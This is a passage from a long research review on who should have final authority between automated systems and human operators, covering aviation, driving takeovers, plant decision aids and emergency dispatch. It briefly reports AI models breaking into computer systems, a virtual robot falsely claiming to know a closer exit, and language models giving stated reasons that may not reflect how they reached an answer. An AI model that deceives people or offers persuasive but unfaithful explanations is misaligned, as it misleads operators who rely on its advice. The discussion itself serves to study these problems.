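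The Help Net Security opinion column *Who will be the Stanislav Petrov in your organization?* was prompted by recent incidents in which AI models broke into real computer systems. It describes Petrov as interrupting an automated process, which overstates what the machine could do. Petrov's job was to report to his superiors, who would have had to decide whether to retaliate. Nobody knows what they would have decided.

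The threshold still supports what Petrov did. Attacks are so rare that most warnings will be false, and five missiles made little sense as an attack, so p was high. Passing on a false warning might have started a nuclear war. Dismissing a true one would have given the leadership some minutes less notice, which was serious, but ground radar would have detected real missiles before they landed.

Petrov also had better grounds for doubt than the operators at Three Mile Island. He could compare the satellite warning with the expected size of an attack and with ground radar, neither of which depended on the satellites. At Three Mile Island, the stuck valve that caused the emergency also made the pressurizer level misleading. But Petrov is famous because the warning was false, so his case doesn't show how often people are right when they disbelieve a machine.

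### Who has the last word

The Tupolev's crew had to decide which authority to obey while the aircraft was already descending. Designers and regulators can settle this beforehand by always letting the human override the machine, letting the machine override the human within set limits, or writing a separate rule for each situation.

Human authority is most valuable when something happens that the designers did not foresee. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, notes that computers can fail because of broken hardware, software errors or bad data. If the computer has final authority, operators may have to watch it constantly on top of their other work. Human authority also keeps power and responsibility with the same person. For a similar reason, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends that every high-risk AI agent have a named human owner who can shut it down, according to Help Net Security.

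This arrangement relies on the operator having attention to spare. Inagaki cites an argument by the engineer William Rouse that people who have time to instruct and monitor an automatic aid could probably do the task without it. In one laboratory experiment that Inagaki reviews, people managed resources more efficiently when they chose for themselves when to switch automation on. In others, though, leaving the choice to people worked less well when their workload changed suddenly, and tired people were less likely to switch on automation that would have helped them.

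Operators also need a simple way to use their authority. In 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally switched the autopilot to a mode for abandoning the landing. The pilot still wanted to land and was entitled to overrule the autopilot throughout, but pushed on the controls to lower the nose without following the correct procedure for cancelling the mode. The autopilot corrected for the push as it would for any disturbance, by pulling the nose up harder. The pilot then pushed harder still, and the aircraft crashed.

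Letting the machine override the person makes the most sense when the person cannot respond in time, or at all. Harel argues in *AI Challenges in Emergency Control Design* that automation should override people only when an accident is imminent and immediate action is essential to prevent it. Inagaki describes a system for combat aircraft that works this way. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system warns the pilot to pull up. It takes control only if the pilot does not respond, perhaps because of a blackout. In the threshold, s is then zero, so no probability of machine error would justify waiting for the pilot.

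A machine can also complete an action that a person has started. In 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded at once to a terrain warning but forgot that they had extended the speed brakes, which slow the aircraft and reduce lift. The aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki thinks that automatic retraction of the brakes could have prevented the crash, and sees little reason for a machine to leave them extended when the pilot has called for full thrust.

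### Hard and soft limits in airliners

Airbus and Boeing both build airliners whose computers pass the pilots' commands to the control surfaces, but the companies limit those commands differently. On Airbus models such as the A320 and A350, the computers normally stop pilots from stalling, overstressing or banking the aircraft too steeply, however far they move the stick. On the Boeing 777 and 787, the controls become heavier as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can exceed it.

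The argument for the Airbus approach is that a frightened pilot who has to avoid a mountain can pull the stick all the way back and get close to the aircraft's best climb without having to judge where the stall begins. Boeing's approach lets a pilot exceed a limit when the alternative is worse, for example by bending the wings to avoid hitting the mountain. Exceeding a limit takes extra force, so a pilot is unlikely to do it by accident.

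Hard limits are only as reliable as the sensors behind them, as the captain of Qantas Flight 72 found. But Boeing's preference for pilot authority did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes, in which software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing's redesigned software compares two sensors, normally acts only once per event, and cannot push harder than the pilots can counter with the control column.

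Accident records are unlikely to settle which approach is safer, because the aircraft also differ in their displays, training and routes. The better choice depends on whether pilots are more likely to exceed a limit by mistake or to need to exceed it. Hard limits seem better at preventing such mistakes, provided that the computers can detect bad data, which they failed to do on the Qantas flight, and return authority to the pilots.

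### A rule for each situation

The best allocation can change within seconds, as Inagaki shows with an engine failure during take-off. Each take-off has a decision speed, V1. The standard rule is to stop if an engine fails below V1 and to continue if it fails above V1, because the runway may by then be too short to stop on. The crew have one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what it means, decide, and begin to brake if necessary.

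Inagaki's mathematical model accounts for false alerts, pilots who misread the situation or hesitate, and different losses from wrong and late decisions. Under the model, the pilot should decide when the aircraft is well below V1. Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, who should decide depends on the circumstances.

In the model, the pilot can keep authority throughout only if the display shows "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure". The existing message means "stop" before V1 and "keep going" after it, so the pilot has to work out which applies. In a later experiment, however, Inagaki and two colleagues found that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than with authority switching between pilot and computer.

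In slower emergencies, the machine can announce an action and carry it out unless the operator objects within a set time. When Inagaki and colleagues simulated a leaking steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant, this arrangement gave the shortest expected time to complete the procedure. Letting the machine act first and inform the operator afterwards put the least mental load on the operator. Even for a single fault, the best arrangement depends on whether time or attention is scarcer.

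A rule also has to work in practice, and the TCAS rule is a good test because it is so clear. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of European radar recordings to check how pilots responded to 1,176 TCAS orders. Pilots followed only 38 per cent of them (Drozdowski and Michalski, *What's going on up there?*). *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the controllers' federation IFATCA, adds that 34 per cent of responses went in the opposite direction.

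The 38 per cent figure probably understates compliance, because it comes from checking the aircraft eight seconds after the order. Pilots have five seconds to react, and a level aircraft then needs about 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent, so a crew that did everything right could narrowly fail the check. Compliance was much better at twelve seconds, but pilots still flew almost a third of the orders incorrectly. When they followed an order correctly, the aircraft passed each other with more vertical separation.

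Pilots sometimes disobey an order because they can see the other aircraft. This was the main reason given in EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA not followed*, a survey of 3,800 pilots, in which respondents put the share of orders not followed at 15 per cent. EASA's *ACAS II* (2020), a bulletin from the European regulator, rejects this reason because the aircraft in view may not be the one that triggered the order, and because distances and heights are easy to misjudge, particularly at night. The Tupolev's crew had seen the Boeing almost a minute before the two aircraft collided.

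The rule still lets pilots disregard a TCAS order that would endanger the aircraft, and UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* keeps the pilot in command responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision. Removing that exception would be a mistake, since TCAS cannot allow for every fault in the aircraft. But a pilot who invokes it should have evidence of a danger that TCAS has not accounted for, and a glimpse of lights through the window is not such evidence.

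Regular simulator training with realistic, unannounced conflicts makes pilots more likely to follow TCAS instructions, according to EUROCONTROL and IATA. Airbus has also linked TCAS to the autopilot to help crews comply. 50 Sky Shades reports that the A380 and A350 can begin the required climb or descent without any action by the pilots, partly because Airbus worried that pilots would respond too slowly or in the wrong way. Pilots can still override the manoeuvre by disconnecting the autopilot.

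## Taking back control in time

A pilot who disconnects the autopilot has control of the aircraft immediately, but may need several seconds to fly it well. Takeover is the transfer of control from machine to person, together with the person's first actions. Researchers have studied it most often in cars, where drivers have only seconds to act and experimenters can repeat the same situation many times.

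### From the request to effective control

Suppose a driver is reading a message on a phone when the car signals them to take over. The driver has to notice the request, look up, see what is ahead and decide whether to brake or steer. They also have to put down the phone, take the wheel and move a foot to the pedals. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate action. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, note that researchers usually define that action as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake more than 10 per cent of the way.

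Drivers carry out the steps of taking back control at different speeds and in different orders. In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (2023), Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues gave 30 drivers four take-over requests each on public roads. In 72 per cent of cases, the driver looked at the instrument panel before taking hold of the wheel, moving a foot to the accelerator and switching off the automation. Every driver had switched it off within ten seconds.

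A driver who has begun to steer may still not be in full control. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues) cites road tests in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to return to watching the road ahead as much as they do in normal driving. Steering also needs a short readjustment. *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) describes a brain-imaging study suggesting that drivers coordinate eye and hand less efficiently just after a takeover than after a long spell of manual driving. This readjustment is separate from the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, which a few extra seconds cannot reverse.

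### A time budget for the slowest driver

The time budget is the time between the request and the point where the automation can no longer cope, such as an obstacle in the lane. Liang and colleagues divide it into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + buffer.

The buffer gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre, and it also allows for drivers who are slower than the designers predicted.

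In an invented example, a car gives seven seconds' notice of a stationary lorry. Of every 1,000 drivers, 950 are typical and 50 are slow. For simplicity, the stages do not overlap.

| Stage | Typical driver | Slow driver |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the request and look up | 0.8 s | 1.5 s |
| Understand the situation and choose an action | 1.0 s | 2.5 s |
| Put down the phone and reach the controls | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
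| Begin to steer | 0.3 s | 0.5 s |
| **Takeover time** | **2.8 s** | **6.5 s** |
| Steer round the lorry | 3.0 s | 3.0 s |
| **Time needed** | **5.8 s** | **9.5 s** |

All 50 slow drivers hit the lorry, even though the average takeover time of about 3.0 seconds would leave a second to spare after the three seconds of steering. If a better display made every typical driver half a second faster, the average would drop to 2.5 seconds, but the same 50 drivers would still crash. If the car gave ten seconds' notice, nobody would crash, even with no improvement in the average.

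Most drivers' real takeover times are close to the average, but some are much longer. Designers therefore need to know how long the slowest drivers take, though no fixed amount of time will be enough for someone who has fallen asleep.

### What the driving experiments found

The main meta-analysis is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues. It covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The table shows how much takeover time differed between two conditions within the same study.

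| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Visual task with the hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The last result is based on five or fewer studies for each type of warning, but it makes sense because a driver looking at a phone can easily miss a light on the dashboard. Once a car has an audible warning, refinements seem to add little. Warnings that also indicated where the hazard was did not make drivers respond faster on average, although they might help drivers choose a better manoeuvre.

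Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, probably because they use it to check their mirrors and adjust their position. A short takeover time is also not always a good sign, since drivers under time pressure in some of the studies responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend giving drivers enough time instead of trying to make them respond as fast as possible.

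The meta-analysis's averages leave out drivers who never responded, which probably makes takeover look easier than it is. Many of the studies also tested the same people repeatedly, which makes them faster. But nearly all used simulators, where drivers know they cannot be hurt and may see less reason to hurry.

Later work supports the doubt about simulators. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars. This is less than half the figure in the meta-analysis, but the drivers and situations also differed, so the difference does not measure the simulator's effect. The shorter time would also be a poor reason to give drivers less notice.

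The newer review also covers the buffer in more detail. In ten studies that recommended a time budget, the average recommendation was 8.65 seconds, with 2.65 seconds for the takeover and a buffer of 6.00 seconds after the driver first steers or brakes. These figures are only a rough guide, because the studies used different speeds and standards of success, and each could recommend only from the few budgets it had tested. Seven seconds is a common choice, but some researchers have found it too short for drivers to become properly aware of the situation.

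### When the machine gives no warning

After a silent failure, the operator's response time also includes the time it takes to notice the problem. In the air traffic control experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, students whose automation normally resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with conflicts it missed than students who had only the highlighting. The two groups did not reliably differ in how many missed conflicts they resolved. Twelve seconds may not matter if two aircraft are still minutes apart, but it is longer than many of the time budgets researchers have tested in cars.

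The students also did worse under strain. For each point their workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale, their odds of resolving a missed conflict were 43 per cent lower. For each extra point of fatigue, the odds were 29 per cent lower. This is worrying because an emergency usually adds to an operator's workload. However, an earlier experiment by the same group found no effect of workload, and neither experiment tested professional controllers.

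### Crashing with eyes on the road

Operators can also fail to act on a danger they are looking at. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars had people supervise a car with simulated automation on a test track for 30 minutes. The researchers had told them the car might not respond to objects in the lane and that they had to step in when needed. Then the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary balloon car or a garbage bag about three seconds ahead. The test car did not brake or give a warning. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it.

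*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) used video to reconstruct what these drivers did. The object first came into view 11 seconds before the car reached it, and the vehicle in front then hid it again. During the last two seconds, all but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road. Yet of those who crashed, a third never touched the wheel, about half never began to steer, and none braked.

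Making drivers hold the wheel did not help. Nine of the 30 drivers required to hold it crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who were not required to. Drivers who were already holding the wheel did not steer any earlier.

The 21 drivers who crashed did not understand that they had to act. Afterwards, 95 per cent of them said they had expected the car to deal with the object, despite what the researchers had told them, and all of them reported high trust in the automation's ability to handle the situation. Drivers with high and low trust showed surprise at about the same time, roughly seven and a half seconds before reaching the object. But those with high trust typically began steering 0.8 seconds later than those with low trust, and a car at 70 km/h travels about 16 metres in that time.

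The researchers suggest that drivers constantly predict how fast an object ahead should grow in their view, and act when it grows faster than expected. A driver who expects the car to brake will let the object grow larger before acting. This would explain why reminders to look at the road did not prevent the crashes, since they did not change the driver's expectation that the car would brake.

Trust cannot be the whole explanation, because 25 drivers with high trust avoided the object. The drivers also rated their trust after the event, so the outcome may have affected their answers. A delay also appeared in the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, where drivers supervising automated steering and speed control responded later, and closer to the hazard, than when they drove by hand.

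### Sleep and individual ability

An alarm can wake a sleeping operator, but sleep inertia, the grogginess and poor thinking that follow waking, may leave the operator unfit to take over. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues had 24 people who were short of sleep nap in a driving simulator for up to an hour. The car then raised their seats and prompted them to take over, with a tone that sounded every five seconds and became continuous near the end. If they had not taken over within 30 seconds, the car stopped.

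People made more driving errors after waking from the deeper stages of sleep than when they were already awake before the takeover request. The length of the nap mattered little. Takeover time was a poor guide to impairment because it increased most after the lightest stage of sleep, so a driver can press the button fairly promptly and still drive badly.

After the drivers woke from deeper sleep, their brain activity still showed signs of sleep while their hearts beat faster than usual. The researchers think the faster heartbeat may be a sign of stress. If so, a more alarming warning might make a drowsy driver more stressed without helping them think more clearly.

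Aviation guidelines recommend that pilots wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. On an Air Canada flight in 2011, a first officer went back to work less than a minute after waking, and seven passengers were injured in an incident that investigators attributed mainly to sleep inertia. Airlines can schedule this recovery time, but a driver woken to take over from an automated car would not have it, because the car cannot warn of an obstacle 20 minutes ahead.

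Differences between people matter even when everyone is awake. Schnebelen and colleagues gave 113 drivers aged 20 to 60 eight seconds to avoid a stationary vehicle in a simulator. The drivers had been reading, and two faster cars were approaching in the lane they needed to move into. Fifty drivers crashed, mostly into the first of those cars. The researchers had already excluded a few people for problems such as losing control or not responding, so the true failure rate may have been higher.

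The drivers also took tests of memory, attention and coordination. Those who succeeded tended to drive more each year and to be better at remembering the positions of squares on a grid and following a moving ball with a mouse. A statistical model based on five such measures classified 71 per cent of drivers correctly. Guessing that everyone would succeed would have been right for 56 per cent, so the tests help somewhat but are far too inaccurate for deciding who may use an automated car.

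Memory for positions might matter because a driver had to remember where the faster cars were while working out how to avoid the obstacle, and one of the cars was in the blind spot three seconds after the request. Slowing down would make this easier, but a louder warning would not. Of the 63 successful drivers, 41 stopped or braked heavily and let both cars pass before changing lanes.

### Giving the operator a better chance

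Longer notice helps if the system can detect the hazard early enough to give it. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time!*, repeated the Volvo scenario with cars that drove themselves and asked the driver to take over either 9 or 18 seconds before reaching the object. All 33 drivers avoided it, as did all 15 in a comparison group who steered throughout, with only their speed automated. Drivers given 18 seconds' notice often began braking before they could see what was wrong.

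The result is encouraging, but with no crashes among 33 drivers, the true crash rate could be as high as about 9 per cent. The experimenters also knew exactly where the object was, whereas the system simulated in the original study could not detect it and so could not have alerted the driver. To give ten seconds' notice at 110 km/h, a car must recognise a problem about 306 metres ahead.

Notice can also be too long. Liang and colleagues propose that results improve as the time budget grows, then slowly get worse, partly because drivers may dismiss an early request as a false alarm. They have not yet measured this curve, and much of the expected decline is in comfort and efficiency, not safety. In one study they review, older drivers preferred 45 seconds' notice to 15. Where the machine can give more notice, helping the slowest drivers seems worth the risk of annoying a few others.

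A staged handover reduces this conflict by starting with a calm request and making it urgent only if the operator does not respond. Bazilinskyy and colleagues tried this on Dutch roads with eight professional driving assessors, in a car that a hidden driver controlled. Only four of the 54 calm requests had to become urgent. But these experts kept watching the traffic even when they did not have to, and the study did not compare staged requests with single ones. An ordinary driver absorbed in a film might ignore the first stage and have only the time after the second to take over.

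For that driver, and for one who is asleep, the best protection is a car that can stop safely by itself. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping provides for this. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, and now allows up to 130 km/h only if the car can change lanes as part of the stop. This condition makes sense because a car standing in a fast lane is an obstacle for everyone behind it. If the car can stop safely, a slow takeover causes a delay instead of a crash. This does not help when the system fails to detect the problem, as in the Volvo study.

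Airliners cannot stop in mid-air, so their crews must keep the skill to fly by hand, and The Straits Times column notes that airlines encourage pilots to do so occasionally for this reason. Drivers respond faster the second time they take over, though part of that gain may come from expecting the request. Schnebelen and colleagues cite a study in which practice made drivers take control sooner but did not improve where they looked. Practice should therefore include working out what is happening on the road as well as taking the wheel.

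## Using AI advice and explanations under pressure

An operator who has taken control may still get advice from a machine. In the resin plant, for example, a panel displayed a suggestion to cut the feed by a tenth. Reading the advice takes time, and the advice may be wrong. It improves decisions if the mistakes it corrects would have done more harm in total than the mistakes it causes.

Suppose a plant has 100 faults. The operator alone would choose the right action for 80 of them, and the aid for 90. Both would be right on 75, only the operator on 5, only the aid on 15, and neither on 5. An operator who always knew when to follow the aid would get 95 right. One who tossed a coin at every disagreement would get 85 right on average, which is better than working alone but worse than following the aid every time.

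*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that 76 of the 87 studies comparing people with and without AI help reported positive results. But *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. An explanation could help close that gap by showing the operator when the AI is wrong, but in an emergency it has to do so quickly.

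### Four levels of support in a formaldehyde plant

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of support in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. They recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed data from 87. They divided the participants into four groups, each with one more kind of support than the last.

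The first group had unranked alarms and procedures on paper. The second had an alarm system that ranked alarms and filtered out non-critical ones. The third also had procedures on the screen. The fourth had all of this plus an AI aid, which detected faults early, described their likely consequences and gave a shortened procedure to suit the situation.

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes the two parts of the project's decision aid. One is a diagram of causes and effects, built from expert knowledge and the physics of the plant. It estimates how likely each fault is and picks the action with the best expected result, much as the override threshold does. The other learned to control the process by trial and error, and recommends specific settings.

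Each participant dealt with three faults. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and the operator had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed. The operator had to switch to a backup that started slowly and regulate a pump to hold the pressure in the meantime.

The third fault came with an alarm flood. The cooling water system stopped working properly in the section that recovers heat from the reactor, and only a worker out in the plant could repair it. The operator had to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18-minute test ended.

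In the two easier faults, people with the AI aid reacted and recovered faster, and set off fewer alarms, than people who had everything except the aid. In the second fault, they also set the pump more accurately and had less serious outcomes. But the aid did not significantly reduce the share of people who failed to manage either fault. Nearly everyone managed the first fault even without the aid, so it had almost no failures to prevent there.

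In the alarm flood, people with the aid acknowledged more alarms than people without it, but that was the only significant difference. Ranking the alarms helped more, as the alarm standards would suggest. People with ranked alarms failed less often and kept the reactor under control for longer than people with unranked ones.

One possible reason is that ranking gives an overloaded operator less to read, while an aid adds another panel. The aid may also have been poorly suited to the third fault, because no action in the control room could fix it. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

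The comparison could also have missed a real benefit, because the last two groups had only 21 people each. If 36 per cent succeed without the aid, groups of that size give a good chance of detecting an improvement only if the aid raises success to about 75 per cent. A smaller improvement could still matter a great deal in a plant.

The evidence for ranking is not very strong either. The researchers made 96 comparisons, and about five would look significant by chance alone. The result for failures in the alarm flood had a p-value of 0.034, so chance would produce a difference at least that large about once in 30 tries. The faster reactions with AI had p-values below 0.001, so they are much less likely to be due to chance.

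### Predicting which operators will fail

Amazu and colleagues also tried to predict failures from records that a plant's control system could collect without cameras or sensors on the operator. These included the number of alarms, how many the operator acknowledged, how many screens they opened and how long they took to respond.

Their better model, a type of Bayesian network, classified 89.5 per cent of attempts correctly, compared with about 72 per cent for always predicting success. It identified 78 per cent of failures, and 84 per cent of its predictions of failure were correct. The number of alarms and the type of fault were the most useful predictors. The time an operator took to switch to manual control did not help, which fits the finding from driving that a quick takeover is not always a good one.

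A plant could not yet use this as an early warning. The model used the record of the whole attempt, including the total number of alarms, so the operator might already have lost control by the time the clearest evidence appeared. Failures were also common in the experiment. If only 1 per cent of attempts ended in failure and the model was equally accurate, about 12 per cent of its warnings would be correct.

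The researchers' second model, a logistic regression, was right 86 per cent of the time. The two models give quite different estimates of how often each group succeeds in the alarm flood.

| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Unranked alarms and paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Ranked alarms and paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Ranked alarms and on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
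| The same, plus AI advice | 31% | 45% |

The AI group did worse than people with ranked alarms and paper according to the Bayesian network, but did best according to the logistic regression. The logistic regression treats the four levels of support as steps on a scale, so it tends to show steady improvement from each level to the next. The Bayesian network can show a peak in the middle, but with about 20 people in a group, a few lucky attempts could produce one. Both models put unranked alarms last, and both put the AI group's chance of success below 50%.

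### Warnings for emergency dispatchers

An older trial, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), tested machine advice during real emergency calls in Copenhagen. When someone's heart stops outside hospital, the dispatcher who answers the call has to recognise the cardiac arrest, send help and talk the caller through chest compressions. A model analysed the calls as they happened, updating its estimate of the chance of a cardiac arrest every second. If the model flagged a suspected arrest, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw a warning.

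Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed cardiac arrests (93.1 per cent) when the model's warning was shown, and 304 of 336 (90.5 per cent) when it was hidden. The difference was not statistically significant. Dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the model had identified them about 20 seconds sooner.

The trial had little chance of showing a benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a gain of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without warnings did so well that even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. The results are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of almost seven points. Dispatchers may also have learned from the warnings and applied what they learned to calls without them, which would have hidden some of the benefit.

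Dispatchers missed 22 cardiac arrests despite a correct warning on the screen, probably because about 82 per cent of the warnings were false. Across all the calls it processed, the model detected 85.0 per cent of arrests, compared with 77.5 per cent for dispatchers. But when dispatchers suspected an arrest, they were right 55.8 per cent of the time, while the model was right only 17.8 per cent of the time.

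If dispatchers had obeyed every warning, including those hidden from them, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest. That might well be worthwhile for a city, since it would increase such dispatches by only 2.7 per cent. But a dispatcher handling one call knows mainly that these warnings are usually wrong. A clear rule on when to obey them, with the reason for it, might have helped more than a better display. In hindsight, Blomberg and colleagues thought they should have given the dispatchers more education.

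The warnings also came without reasons, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out. Showing a phrase from the call, such as "she's making a snoring noise", would have given the dispatcher something to ask about, though the trial did not test this.

Later research has produced more systems than trials. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a review from July 2026, includes only three studies on recognising cardiac arrest and activating the emergency response. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) report growing interest in large language models and in systems that combine several kinds of data, but call for testing in real dispatch centres before routine use. The Copenhagen result shows why such testing is needed. The model was about as accurate on live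 calls as on recordings, and the problem was what dispatchers did with its warnings.

### Explaining the aid before anyone needs it

Designers can explain an aid before people use it, while it is giving advice, or after the event. Explaining it beforehand takes no time away from handling the emergency.

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, studied this with 72 psychology students who steered a simulated ship to avoid another one. An aid recommended a direction, and the students had eight seconds to choose. Its advice to turn was correct 28 times out of 32. The students had learned a navigation rule to turn right and pass behind the other ship. In an earlier experiment with the same task, students often rejected good advice to turn left because it broke this rule.

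In the new experiment, the researchers made the aid weigh the rule against safety and efficiency, and told the students that it did. The students followed correct advice to turn 72 per cent of the time, up from 66 per cent in the earlier experiment, and followed wrong advice 68 per cent of the time, down from 85 per cent.

These comparisons are between separate experiments, and both the aid and the instructions had changed, so the instructions may not explain all of the improvement. The paper also gives two figures for how often the earlier students followed advice to turn left, 48 and 63 per cent, and the new figure of 61 per cent is higher than only the first. The abstract reports that students steered more safely, but according to the general discussion, the comparison with the earlier experiment did not confirm this.

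Telling people where an aid is likely to fail has better support. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people supervised a changing process with AI advice. The group that learned where the AI could make errors performed better, especially when the AI was wrong, and did not trust it any less afterwards.

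The operator of the resin plant used this kind of knowledge to discount the advice panel. One sentence of instruction, learned months earlier, took the place of an explanation the operator had no time to read. However, designers can only warn people about weaknesses they know of. Airbus could not have warned the Qantas crew about a pattern of false data that its engineers had not foreseen.

### Confidence and reasons while the clock is running

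During an emergency, an aid can show its current action, its next planned action, its reasons, or its confidence level. Confidence is the quickest of these to read, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether showing it helps.

In their second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues showed half of 56 students a confidence figure beside each recommendation. The figure made no significant difference to how often students followed the aid, how much they trusted it or how safely they steered. When the advice was wrong, 61 per cent of students who saw the figure followed the advice, as did 51 per cent of the others. That difference could easily be chance, but it does not suggest that the figure helped students notice errors.

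The confidence figures the aid displayed may have been part of the problem. They ranged only from 65 to 80 per cent, although the aid was right about 59 per cent of the time on the hardest problems and always right on the easiest. A student who took the figures literally would have trusted the aid too much on hard problems and too little on easy ones.

The students also seem to have judged the difficulty for themselves. With or without the confidence figure, they followed the aid on 81 per cent of the easiest problems and 64 per cent of the hardest. They saw a score after every attempt, so they could learn when the aid tended to fail. An operator facing a rare emergency has had no such practice and might benefit more from the figure, if it is accurate.

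Other experiments are more favourable, though they provide little evidence about how people respond when an alarm is sounding. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw the AI's confidence were better at following its advice when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. Detailed reasons had little immediate effect on this ability, although people found them helpful. Questions from the AI that prompted people to think also improved their judgement. *Beyond Predictions* (2025), a study of 272 people estimating incomes, found that describing the AI's strengths and weaknesses calibrated trust slightly better than showing confidence alone.

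Explanations can also come too often. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested explanations supporting the AI's answer. People's final decisions were 10 to 19 per cent more accurate when they saw these only at moments of low trust, but accuracy in a diagnosis task fell when they saw them every time. An aid in a control room would first have to estimate the operator's trust in it. That trust might be low for good reason, and an explanation supporting the AI's answer would then do harm.

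Under time pressure, people may not read explanations at all. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, a 2021 study, experts only occasionally asked an AI agent for explanations, mainly because they felt short of time. They usually asked when the agent's choice differed from their own first decision. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but it does not protect against mistakes that the operator and the machine both make.

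An expert may also have little use for the explanation. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, seafarers first judged each traffic situation alone, then saw the assistant's recommendation with scores showing how much speed and rudder had influenced it. They generally said this did not change what they intended to do. Most had already judged the situation correctly, as had the assistant, so they had no reason to change.

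### How a good reason can support a bad answer

The harder test of an explanation is whether it helps people reject wrong advice. Labroots' *Human Performance Collapses When AI Is Wrong* (2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses worked with AI on ten past patient cases and did much worse when the AI was wrong. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, by the developers of a method for testing people and AI together, argues that an average can hide this because many small improvements can outweigh a rare disaster.

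Explanations don't reliably solve the problem in medicine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that explanations and displays of uncertainty, which featured in 53 of the studies it reviewed, had both good and bad effects.

An explanation gives the operator something to check, but it also makes the aid look competent. An operator with time may check the explanation and catch the error, while one in a hurry may notice only that the advice sounds well informed and feel less need to check it.

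Suppose an aid is right 80 per cent of the time. It gives a convincing reason for 95 per cent of its right answers and 85 per cent of its wrong ones. A convincing reason should raise the operator's confidence only from 80 to about 82 per cent. An operator who feels almost certain after reading it, and so skips a check, is worse off than one who was given no reason.

An explanation is more useful when it names a reading that the operator can check. Suppose the aid's stated reason is that cooling water flow is below 20 litres a minute, and the operator looks at a separate meter. If that meter also shows a flow below 20 in 98 per cent of cases where the advice is right and 30 per cent where it is wrong, a matching reading raises the chance that the advice is right to about 93 per cent. A reading that doesn't match lowers it to about 10 per cent. Most of the benefit comes from the meter, and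 the explanation helps by identifying which meter to check.

Designers should therefore judge an explanation by what people do with it when the advice is wrong. Asking people whether they found it clear or helpful will favour persuasive explanations. A persuasive message can work well without being true, as when the virtual robot falsely claimed to know a closer exit.

### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

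Language models make the problem worse because they can write a convincing reason for almost anything. A model writes its explanation the same way it writes its answer, by producing text that fits what came before. It learned to do this from human writing, including experts' sensible reasons for their conclusions. Nothing in the process requires the explanation to describe the calculations that led to the answer.

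Suppose a model reads a list of alarms and advises the operator to cut the feed "because cooling flow is low". The order of the list may have influenced this advice, just as reordering multiple-choice options changed models' answers in the experiments described earlier. The explanation would still mention the cooling flow, because an engineer's would. Even if the flow is low and the advice is right, the operator would be wrong to conclude that the model will change its advice when the flow recovers.

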